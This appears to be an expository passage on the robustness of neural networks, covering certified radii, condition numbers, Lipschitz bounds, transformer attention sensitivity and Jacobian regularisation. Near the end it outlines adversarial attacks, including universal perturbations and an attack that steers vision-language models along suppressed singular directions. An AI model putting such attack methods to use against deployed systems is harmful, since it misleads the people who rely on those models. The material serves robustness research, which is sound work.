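In the notation of the previous section, a certified radius at x is a lower bound on r_F, the distance from x to the nearest input that the network labels differently. It gives no information about r_g, the distance to the nearest input whose correct label is different. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) counts the radius as zero wherever the network's label is wrong. This works on a test set, where the correct labels are known.

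### Distance to the nearest ill-posed problem

Numerical analysts had already connected sensitivity with distance. They call an input ill-posed when its condition number is infinite. For inverting a matrix, the ill-posed inputs are the singular matrices, the ones that have no inverse. If Σ is the set of singular matrices and d(A, Σ) the distance from A to the nearest of them, then

cond(A) = ‖A‖ / d(A, Σ)

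The example matrix in the first section stretches vectors by 3 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. Reducing the 0.5 to 0 makes the matrix singular, and no smaller change does. The formula gives 3/0.5 = 6, which is the matrix's condition number. Cucker calls this result the Condition Number Theorem and credits Jim Demmel with a systematic search for similar relations in other problems.

For problems with finitely many answers, where the usual condition number is useless, Cucker describes a remedy due to Jim Renegar, which is to adopt the relation as a definition. The ill-posed inputs are then the points on the boundaries between answers. For a classifier, these are the inputs at which the two highest logits tie, and the condition number of the decision at x is ‖x‖/r_F(x). In the example with L = 3 it is about 7, whichever of the three sets of logits one uses. The certified radius gives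 an upper bound on it:

‖x‖ / r_F(x) ≤ √2 L‖x‖ / m

The condition number of the logits has nearly the same form as this bound, but it divides by the size of the logits instead of the margin. Adding 100 to every logit therefore changes the condition number greatly without affecting the bound.

The analogy holds well at the boundary. No finite precision can guarantee the answer for an ill-posed input, and rounding can change a language model's next word when two tokens are nearly tied, as a later section describes. The analogy needs more care away from the boundary. The matrix theorem connects two separately defined quantities, so one can learn the distance from the sensitivity, whereas the relation for a classifier holds by definition and one still has to find r_F.

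Dividing the score by the slope at x, instead of by L, gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary that can be too large or too small. *The complexity and geometry of numerically solving polynomial systems* (2012) uses the question of whether x² + y² is at most π to show how the relation can fail. Let the score be π − x² − y², so the answer is yes when the score is at least zero. At the point (1.7, 0), the score is 0.252 and the slope is 3.4, so the estimate is 0.074, close to the true distance of 0.072. At the centre of the circle, the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is only 1.77 away. For the score 1 + 0.1 sin(1000x), the estimate is too small. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is 100, which suggests a boundary 0.01 away, but the score is never negative, so the decision never changes.

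Even within numerical analysis, whether an ill-conditioned problem is close to an ill-posed one can depend on which changes count as small. Rump (1999), in *Ill-conditionedness needs not be componentwise near to ill-posedness for least squares problems*, constructs a matrix with four rows and three columns, one of whose entries is a small number ε. Its componentwise condition number is greater than 1/ε, so it grows without bound as ε shrinks. Replacing ε by 0 makes the problem ill-posed, and this is a small change in the Euclidean norm. But if each entry may change only in proportion to its own size, the problem becomes ill-posed only when the allowed change reaches 100%. The ink-only changes to handwritten digits have the same proportional form, so a large componentwise condition number does not by itself show that such a change could easily alter the label.

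### High confidence close to a boundary

Users of a classifier often read its top softmax probability as confidence. This probability depends only on the gaps between the logits. Multiplying the logits by ten in the example raised it from 65% to 99.8% without moving the decision boundary. Estimating the distance to the boundary requires dividing the logit gap by its sensitivity to the input, which the softmax probability does not take into account.

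An input can therefore be very close to a boundary and still get a confident answer. Suppose the two logits are 5 tanh(1000x) and −5 tanh(1000x), which puts the boundary at x = 0. At x = 0.01, the margin is almost exactly 10 and the classifier gives the first class a probability of 99.995%. At x = −0.01, it is equally confident of the second class. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small training loss at a point while its Lipschitz constant around that point is arbitrarily large. Low confidence does not prove that a boundary is nearby either. A classifier whose logits are 0.1 and 0 for every input gives the first class a probability of only about 52%, but its decision never changes.

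The problem is the scores, since more informative scores could produce the same decisions. In the tanh example, the decision depends only on the sign of x, so x itself could be the score, and its absolute value would be the exact distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues show that such a score, the signed distance function, also exists for the most accurate possible classifier, but we can't write it down because that classifier's boundary is unknown.

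If L is known, the model's confidence gives a lower bound on the distance to a different decision. When the top class has probability p, the second can have at most 1 − p. The ratio of the two under softmax is e^m, so the margin m is at least log(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 99% therefore means a margin of at least 4.6, which certifies a radius of 1.08 if L = 3 but only 0.001 if L = 3000.

Many confidences are also too close to 100% to tell inputs apart. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 99.999% for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The logit margin keeps differences that rounding the probability would hide.

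In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether that margin ranks inputs by their distance from the boundary. They used 32 image classifiers trained to resist attack, and estimated the distance for each of 10,000 test images by searching for the closest image that the classifier labels differently. The rank correlations imply that comparing two images' margins identifies the one closer to the boundary between 84% and 93% of the time for 30 of the classifiers, and 64% and 72% of the time for the other two. The figure for the condition number in the previous section was about 67%, though that was on an undefended network and with a different measure of distance.

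If a network were equally sensitive around every input, ranking inputs by margin and by distance to the boundary would give the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the orders are nearly the same when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances towards the boundary. A small Lipschitz constant is not enough, because it only limits how large the margin can be at a given distance, so a more distant input may still have a smaller margin. Overall robustness does not show which networks have reliable margins either, since one of the two exceptions was the third most robust of the 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Anyone using margins as a stand-in for distance has to check them against attacks on the same network.

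Distance to the decision boundary may also help to find wrong answers. *RAT* (2025) compares several scores for telling correct labels from incorrect ones. All of them did worse on high-confidence predictions alone, but the performance of distance to the boundary declined the least. Distance is still only a statistical clue, because an input close to the boundary can be classified correctly.

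## Lipschitz constants: bounds on sensitivity over all inputs

If the Lipschitz constant L is overestimated, the certified radius m/(√2 L) is still valid but is too small by the same factor, as happened with the ordinary classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues tested. A useful certificate therefore requires either a tighter bound on L or a network trained to keep L small.

### Multiplying the layer norms

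Suppose one layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has L₂. Two inputs a distance d apart are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. A layer that multiplies by a matrix A has constant ‖A‖, and activation functions such as ReLU and tanh have constant 1. For a network with p layers, this gives

L ≤ ‖Aₚ‖ ‖Aₚ₋₁‖ … ‖A₁‖

The product of the layers' norms is easy to compute, but it can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose the first layer of a two-layer network multiplies one input by 100 and the other by 0.01, then applies a ReLU. The second layer multiplies the first result by 0.01 and the second by 100. Both matrices have norm 100, so the product is 10,000. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches, so the scalings cancel and only the ReLU remains, which gives a true constant of 1.

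The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most, after passing through that layer and its activation function, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much the product overestimates the constant in an idealised case where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. A ReLU can improve their alignment by switching off the units where they disagree in sign, but even the best pattern of switching leaves an overlap of only about 1/π. Each activation layer therefore lowers the constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

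Scaman and Virmaux also trained small ReLU networks with only two inputs, so that a grid search could find the steepest slope almost exactly. The pairwise bound in the table is their own improvement, which accounts for how well each pair of neighbouring layers can align.

| Layers | Product of norms | Pairwise bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
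| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The ten-layer network's steepest slope is 2.6 times that of the four-layer one, but its product is almost 600 times as large. The product is therefore a poor way to compare the sensitivity of ordinary networks of different depths. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 36 million and the pairwise bound is about 5 million, and nobody knows how close either is to the true Lipschitz constant.

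### Computing tighter bounds

A ReLU network is linear across any region of inputs where the same units are active, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over all the patterns of active units that occur. With 20 hidden units there are up to about a million patterns, and with 100 up to about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks.

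In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which gives an upper bound in polynomial time. It uses the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Consider a network that computes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), for which the product of norms is √13 × √2, or about 5.1. Let the input change by t, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the two ReLU terms. The slope limits put a between 0 and 3t and b between 0 and 2t, so a(3t − a) and b(2t − b) cannot be negative. Expanding the brackets confirms that

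9t² − (a − b)² = (3t − a − b)² + b² + 2a(3t − a) + 3b(2t − b)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most 3|t| and the Lipschitz constant is at most 3. LipSDP searches for the multipliers, here 2 and 3, that give the smallest bound provable in this way. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem over matrices that efficient algorithms can solve.

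The true constant in this example is 1, because the network's output is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. LipSDP cannot find this value because it ignores biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds before the activation function. The network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10) has the same weights and so gets the same bound, which must be at least 3 because this network's slope is 3 between x = 0 and x = 5. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the number of hidden units. They also give the example ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)), which is 0 for every x although the product of norms is a million. A method that uses only the slope limits can do no better, since it must allow for both ReLUs having slope 1 at once.

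Other researchers found counterexamples to the more general version of LipSDP, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only diagonal matrices of multipliers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) rates LipSDP's bounds as the tightest available in polynomial time, but reports that LipSDP has severe difficulty with deep and wide networks. A newer method, ECLipsE, splits the large problem into one smaller problem per layer. New exact methods also appeared in 2025 and 2026, but their running time still grows exponentially.

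Rescaling a network's weights can achieve part of the gain from semidefinite methods with less computation. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the product of norms. In the example with factors of 100 and 0.01, a suitable rescaling reduces the product from 10,000 to the true value of 1. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer MNIST classifier with 100 units per layer. The plain product was 26.8, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.9 in almost five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling gave 21.9 in half a minute, a little over half of the improvement. Semidefinite methods are practical for networks of this size, which are tiny by current standards.

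### Networks built to have a small constant

The alternative is to design the layers so that the product of their constants is small. If every layer has constant 1, the bound for the whole network is also 1. Spectral normalisation achieves this by dividing each matrix by its norm, but directions that a layer stretched less than the maximum then shrink, and the shrinkage accumulates over many layers. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Since no direction is stretched more than another, misalignment between the matrices cannot make the bound loose.

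Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal while a network learns. One adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which keeps the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that they are. Another computes each matrix from unrestricted numbers, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the network could learn an angle and use the rotation by that angle, which is orthogonal for any angle. A third changes the update rule so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The activation function also affects whether the network preserves length. ReLU can shorten a vector because it replaces negative numbers with zero, whereas sorting numbers within small groups or taking absolute values keeps the length the same.

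A Lipschitz constant of 1 gives useful certificates only if the margins are large, so the training objective must also reward large margins. Brau and colleagues compare how the margin changes around one photograph in two networks. In an ordinary network, the margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin falls slowly enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

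The strongest recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks labelled correctly, and the percentage that they both labelled correctly and certified at a given Euclidean radius.

| Image set | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
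|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by two-thirds of a brightness step already gives a change of length 36/255. For a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the researchers trained a separate network, which labelled 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%. An earlier 1-Lipschitz network had certified 14.2%. The newer network is still much less accurate than ResNet-18, an ordinary network that has around a hundredth as many parameters and labels about 70% of ImageNet correctly.

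Larger networks helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR, making them larger still improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy until the researchers added synthetic training images. More data may not close the gap. An earlier study cited by Brau and colleagues found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added only about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

Kuang and colleagues question whether such specialised layers are necessary. They train networks with an explicit limit on the ordinary product of norms and replace each activation with the pair cos x and sin x. Since sin²x + cos²x = 1, this pair changes at the same rate for every x, so no unit can go dead as in the ReLU example. At most of the limits they tested for classification, these networks fitted the data better than four specialised designs. The product is a loose bound for a network trained without regard to it,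 but training can find weights for which it is much tighter.

Some direct evidence also links a smaller bound to less brittleness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes to the input. However, the two were also trained with different algorithms, and one pair is not enough to establish how reliably the bound would rank other networks.

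Errors in the program that computes a certificate can make the certificate invalid. The power method, the usual way to compute a matrix norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that one faulty program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded too often for this to be true.

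### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers, and the argument above fails for their central operation, self-attention. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to. The weights come from a softmax over products of token vectors, so the input affects both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

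A tiny attention layer shows the problem. Let each token be a single number and set all the layer's weights to 1. A token with value a attends to itself and to an earlier token with value b. The scores are a² and ab, so at a = 0 both are zero and the output is the plain average, b/2. If a now rises slightly, the score of the earlier token rises by b times as much, and the average shifts towards b, which is itself a distance b away. The slope with respect to a is

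1/2 + b²/4

This is 25.5 when b = 10 and about 2,500 when b = 100. Since b has no upper limit, no single number bounds the slope for every input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

Transformers usually rescale each token's vector before attention, which limits its size and makes it possible to bound attention's sensitivity. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives a bound that grows with the square of the largest permitted input size, as in the example. The rescaling also adds sensitivity, because it greatly magnifies differences between vectors when the entries within each vector are nearly equal.

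Whether the bound also grows with the length of the text depends on how one measures the change. Castin, Ablin and Peyré showed in 2024 that, for inputs of limited size, the Lipschitz constant of attention can grow like the square root of the number of tokens. If 4,096 tokens all attend only to the first one, and its value vector moves by 1, then every output moves by 1 and the Euclidean length of the whole change is √4096 = 64. Emadi measures only the most affected token, whose output moves by 1 in this example, so his bound does not contain the sequence length. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, independently derived a broader collection of length-independent bounds, which hold locally. Such a bound suits next-word prediction, which depends on the final token's output, but it does not limit the total change across a long document.

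Attention can concentrate on a few tokens and still be sensitive to changes in the scores. Emadi shows that this sensitivity depends on how evenly the attention can be divided into two groups. If p is the share of one group, the sensitivity is proportional to the largest value of 4p(1 − p) over all groupings. This value is 1, the maximum, when two tokens each have half the attention, and 0.04 when a single token has 99%. In three training runs of a model with 774 million parameters, the average weight on the most attended token rose from 1% to 17%, but in every layer sampled the sensitivity stayed near its maximum for at least half of the tokens.

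The bound can also grow exponentially with depth. A transformer adds the output of each block to the block's input, so even a block with constant 1 can double the difference between two inputs. Twenty-four such blocks give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Leaving out the addition avoids this doubling, but according to Budzinskiy and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant then falls rapidly with depth and the network loses the ability to tell inputs apart.

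### Training transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture to make a global bound possible. In a network with N layers, they replaced each addition with a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the old vector and 1/N on the block's output. They also reduced the attention scores, removed the rescaling of token vectors, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

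A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly on Shakespeare's works. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Ordinary internet text was much harder. The next table gives results for models with 145 million parameters.

| Limit on each matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation observed |
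|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With a margin of 10, this bound would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶⁰. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the certificate would not cover even the smallest change a computer could make to such a number.

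The bound is probably far above the real sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the small activations suggest the model operates far from the worst case. Predicting text also cannot require a constant this large. Two different prompts of equal length differ in at least one token. If different tokens always have vectors at least 0.1 apart, and no logit ever varies by more than 100, then the difference in a logit between two prompts is at most 1,000 times the distance between them. A classical theorem on extending Lipschitz functions then guarantees that some function matches the model's logits on all possible prompts and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1,000 over all inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that a transformer of reasonable size can compute this function, or that training would find it.

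Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz control in transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. In *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), for example, a transformer that judges generated images collapsed during training until the researchers limited its sensitivity. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate based on the number of edits to the input rather than the distance between vectors, which is closer to how prompts vary.

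### Does robustness cost expressive power?

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not limit the decisions a classifier can make, because dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L changes none of its decisions. Many constrained networks have low accuracy, which has led people to suspect the constraint, but the paper attributes the loss largely to the training objective, whose settings determine how much accuracy the network loses in exchange for larger margins.

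Brau and colleagues also cite proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, and that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can too if they add each block's input to its output. They know of no corresponding result for functions with several outputs, such as the logits of a multi-class classifier.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why size may matter all the same. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise in their labels should permit. Under certain conditions on the data and the model, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

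√(nd/p)

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. MNIST has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million. Taken at face value, a model with 470,000 parameters would need a constant of about 10, and one with 47 million could manage with about 1. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the numbers are only illustrative.

This is compatible with the reply by Béthune and colleagues. Bubeck and Sellke require the model to reproduce label values of fixed size, such as −1 and 1. Dividing the model's output by 10 would preserve its decisions and lower its Lipschitz constant, but the outputs would no longer fit the labels. The law concerns how smoothly a model of limited size can memorise noisy data, while the reply concerns which decisions a smooth function can represent. LipNeXt improves with size on ImageNet, which fits the law but is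 weak evidence for it, because larger networks usually improve for other reasons too.

Even if a stable and accurate network exists, training may not find it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, construct classification problems for which training any network of a fixed architecture gives a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems, but their size must vary with the data. The paper also describes cases in which a good network exists as an approximate minimiser of a standard training objective, yet no randomised algorithm can compute it with probability above one half.

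These are worst-case theorems about specially constructed problems, and like Hotelling's bound on elimination, they may have little relevance to ordinary ones. LipNeXt's certificates on CIFAR-10 show that training can find a network that is stable at a small radius and correct on four-fifths of the test images. On ImageNet and internet text, nobody has yet trained a network that has a useful global bound and matches the accuracy of ordinary networks. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the tasks and how much from the architectures and training methods.

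## Jacobians: sensitivity at one input

A Lipschitz constant over all inputs depends on where the network is steepest, which may be far from any real photograph. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give the example of an ideal robust classifier that is almost flat within each class and changes sharply between classes. The sharp transitions make its global Lipschitz constant large, even though the classifier is insensitive at nearly every input it will receive. The Jacobian at one input describes the sensitivity there, and its main features are practical to compute even for large networks.

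### Worst, typical and chosen directions

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two logits, and the rows of its Jacobian J at x are (3, 0) and (4, 5). A small change to the first input alone moves the logits along (3, 4), which has length 5, so the change grows fivefold. A change to the second input alone also grows fivefold. But a change that raises both inputs equally grows 6.7 times, and one that raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount grows only 2.2 times. These two directions are the right singular vectors of J, and the factors 6.7 and 2.2 (exactly √45 and √5) are its singular values. No small change grows by more than the largest singular value, and testing the inputs one at a time would miss the direction that grows this much.

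The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √50, or about 7.1. Dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs gives √(50/2) = 5, the typical (root-mean-square) effect of a change in a random direction.

The decision depends on the gap between the two logits. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the gap's gradient, (1, 5), which has length 5.1. The gap therefore changes fastest, by 5.1 per unit, when most of the change is in the second input. Along the top singular vector it changes by only 4.2 per unit, because both logits rise together.

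| Question about a small change at x | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How far can it move the logits? | Largest singular value | 6.7 |
| How far does a random one typically move them? | Frobenius norm / √(number of inputs) | 5.0 |
| How far does changing only the first input move them? | One directional derivative | 5.0 |
| How fast can it close the gap between the logits? | Length of the gap's gradient | 5.1 |

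The worst-case and typical effects of an input change are similar when a network has two inputs, but not when it has many. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and ten logits, so its Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, and the Frobenius norm is at most √10 times the largest. The typical effect of a random change of unit length is the Frobenius norm divided by √784 = 28, which is between 1/28 and about 1/9 of the worst-case effect. A network can therefore tolerate visible noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

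### Power iteration

An ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input numbers and 1,000 logits has a Jacobian with about 150 million entries at every input. Power iteration estimates the largest singular value without storing the matrix. It starts with a random direction v and computes Jv, the rate at which the logits change along v. It then computes Jᵀ(Jv) by backpropagation. The result, rescaled to length 1, becomes the new v, and the two steps repeat. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the part along the top one grows relative to the others.

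In the example, the squared singular values are 45 and 5, so each round multiplies the component along the top direction by nine relative to the other component. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates ‖Jv‖ are 5, 6.67 and 6.708, and the last is correct to three decimals. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) uses ten rounds for each estimate, and 98.6% of its estimates met the convergence criterion.

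If the top two singular values are close, the direction takes many iterations to converge. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect well-separated singular values in deep networks, although clusters of close values can remain.

Common adversarial attacks repeatedly run the network forwards, backpropagate, and move the input in the direction that changes the output most. Roth and colleagues prove that training a network against one such attack is equivalent to penalising the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a change to the input. The equivalence is exact only where the network is linear over the whole distance the attack covers.

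Sensitive directions can also be similar from one input to another. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) used only 64 images to compute a generalised form of singular vectors for the Jacobians of hidden layers. Adding the same resulting pattern to each of 50,000 images fooled the classifier on more than 60% of them.

### Average sensitivity and accuracy on new images

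Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared the sensitivity of different networks, whereas Beerens and Higham compared the sensitivity of one network at different inputs. Novak, Bahri and colleagues wanted to predict accuracy on new images rather than resistance to attack. They trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with randomly chosen widths, depths, activation functions and training methods. For CIFAR-10, they kept the 2,160 that labelled every training image correctly, so that their accuracy differed only on test images. They measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, averaged over the test images.

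Networks with smaller Jacobian norms tended to have higher test accuracy on all the image collections tested. The change that improved test accuracy also lowered the norm in each comparison of networks that differed in one respect, such as correct or random training labels, or training on small batches or on all the data at once. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the result to convolutional networks, using random input changes, and found that sensitivity predicted test loss even before training.

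The measure was less reliable for single images. Those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. These small norms come from the softmax. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.001 when p is 99.9% or 0.1%, a confident mistake looks as insensitive as a confident correct answer.

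Novak and colleagues think their result reflects a property of natural images, whose correct labels rarely depend on small changes. They warn against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct answer may itself be sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Penalising the Jacobian during training

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, tested whether lowering the Jacobian makes a network more robust, which a correlation across networks cannot show. They added the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian to the training objective. Computing this norm exactly takes one backpropagation per class, so they estimated it by backpropagating once from a random unit vector in logit space and multiplying the squared length of the result by the number of classes. In the two-logit example, picking the first logit gives 2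 × 9 = 18 and picking the second gives 2 × 41 = 82, which average to the correct 50. The errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images, and training an MNIST classifier took about 1.3 times as much computation as usual.

The next table compares the penalty with two older techniques: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights. The last column gives accuracy on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits.

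| Training on MNIST | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 32.9 | 80.4% |
| Weight penalty | 99.2% | 4.6 | 83.3% |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 81.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 81.3% |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 85.7% |

The norm fell by a factor of 30 with no loss of accuracy, so the task did not require most of the original sensitivity. Part of the fall may come from smaller logits, which would not move any decision boundary. But the network also kept more of its accuracy under random noise and two iterative attacks, which smaller logits alone would not explain. On USPS, the network with the smallest norm was less accurate than the one trained with the weight penalty.

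Whether to use the Jacobian of the logits or of the probabilities depends on the purpose. Novak and colleagues found that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian, but *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that it worked somewhat better as a training penalty.

The Jacobian norm may be low at the training images but higher near them. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports results for an MNIST network trained with a penalty on this norm. Its average norm was 0.0315 at the original images and 0.055 at images altered by an attack. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the corresponding norms were higher but almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.143.

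### Compressed networks

Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a product of rank 100 needs about 210,000. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, found that such networks can be as accurate as full ones but easier to attack. In a small MNIST network, the ratio of each layer's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one rose sharply during low-rank training. They think this happens because some singular values grow very large to make up for the missing weights. To prevent this, they kept each layer's singular values within a narrow band during training.

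The table gives their results for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The attack changes each input number by 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the gradient at the original image.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Low-rank, ratio at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
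| Low-rank, ratio exactly 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Low-rank, ratio at most 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Low-rank, ratio exactly 1 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Controlling the singular values clearly helped the compressed networks. But the ratio did not determine robustness here, because the networks with a ratio of exactly 1 did worse than the ordinary network at this attack strength. Two uncompressed networks with a ratio of 1 also did worse, at 45.1% and 41.2%. A one-step attack is weak, so the true accuracies under attack are probably lower for all of these networks.

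The theory behind the repair bounds the network's condition number by multiplying the layers' ratios, together with a factor for each activation function. This bound can fail because the ratio ignores any direction that a layer erases, and low-rank layers erase many. For example, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and erases the second has a ratio of 1. At (0.001, 1) its output is (0.001, 0), so raising the first coordinate by 0.001, about a thousandth of the input's length, doubles the output. The condition number at that input is therefore about 1,000.

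### Directions that a layer suppresses

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, built an attack that uses such directions against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attack alters a picture so that the vectors inside the model line up with the bottom singular vectors of selected weight matrices, the directions that those matrices shrink most. The researchers asked three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters to describe 100 pictures per setting, changing each input number by at most 0.005.

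On Qwen2.5-VL, steering towards the bottom directions damaged the descriptions more than steering towards the top ones, which had only a minor effect. The bottom-direction attack also did more damage than the strongest of six other attacks, by up to 19.7% on Qwen2.5-VL, 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% on Gemma 3, on a score that compares the meaning of the descriptions before and after the attack. An older attack that does not aim at the bottom directions also moved the vectors towards them in some layers, but not in the attention layers.

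The researchers attribute the differences between models to the number of nearly erased directions. This explanation fits Gemma 3, where 12% of the matrices examined have a singular value below 0.001. It does not explain why Qwen2.5-VL, at 25%, was affected more than LLaVA-1.5, at 28%.

Condition numbers make the result less surprising. Multiplying by a matrix can amplify relative error most when the input vector lies along the direction the matrix shrinks most. If a layer shrinks the main component of a vector more than it shrinks small errors in other directions, those errors become larger relative to the output.

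The top singular values of the whole network's Jacobian may still matter. The study examined individual weight matrices, and the earlier layers had to turn a tiny change in the picture into a large change in the internal vectors. But limiting only the largest singular value of each layer does not rule out this kind of failure.

### Sensitivity concentrated on a few inputs

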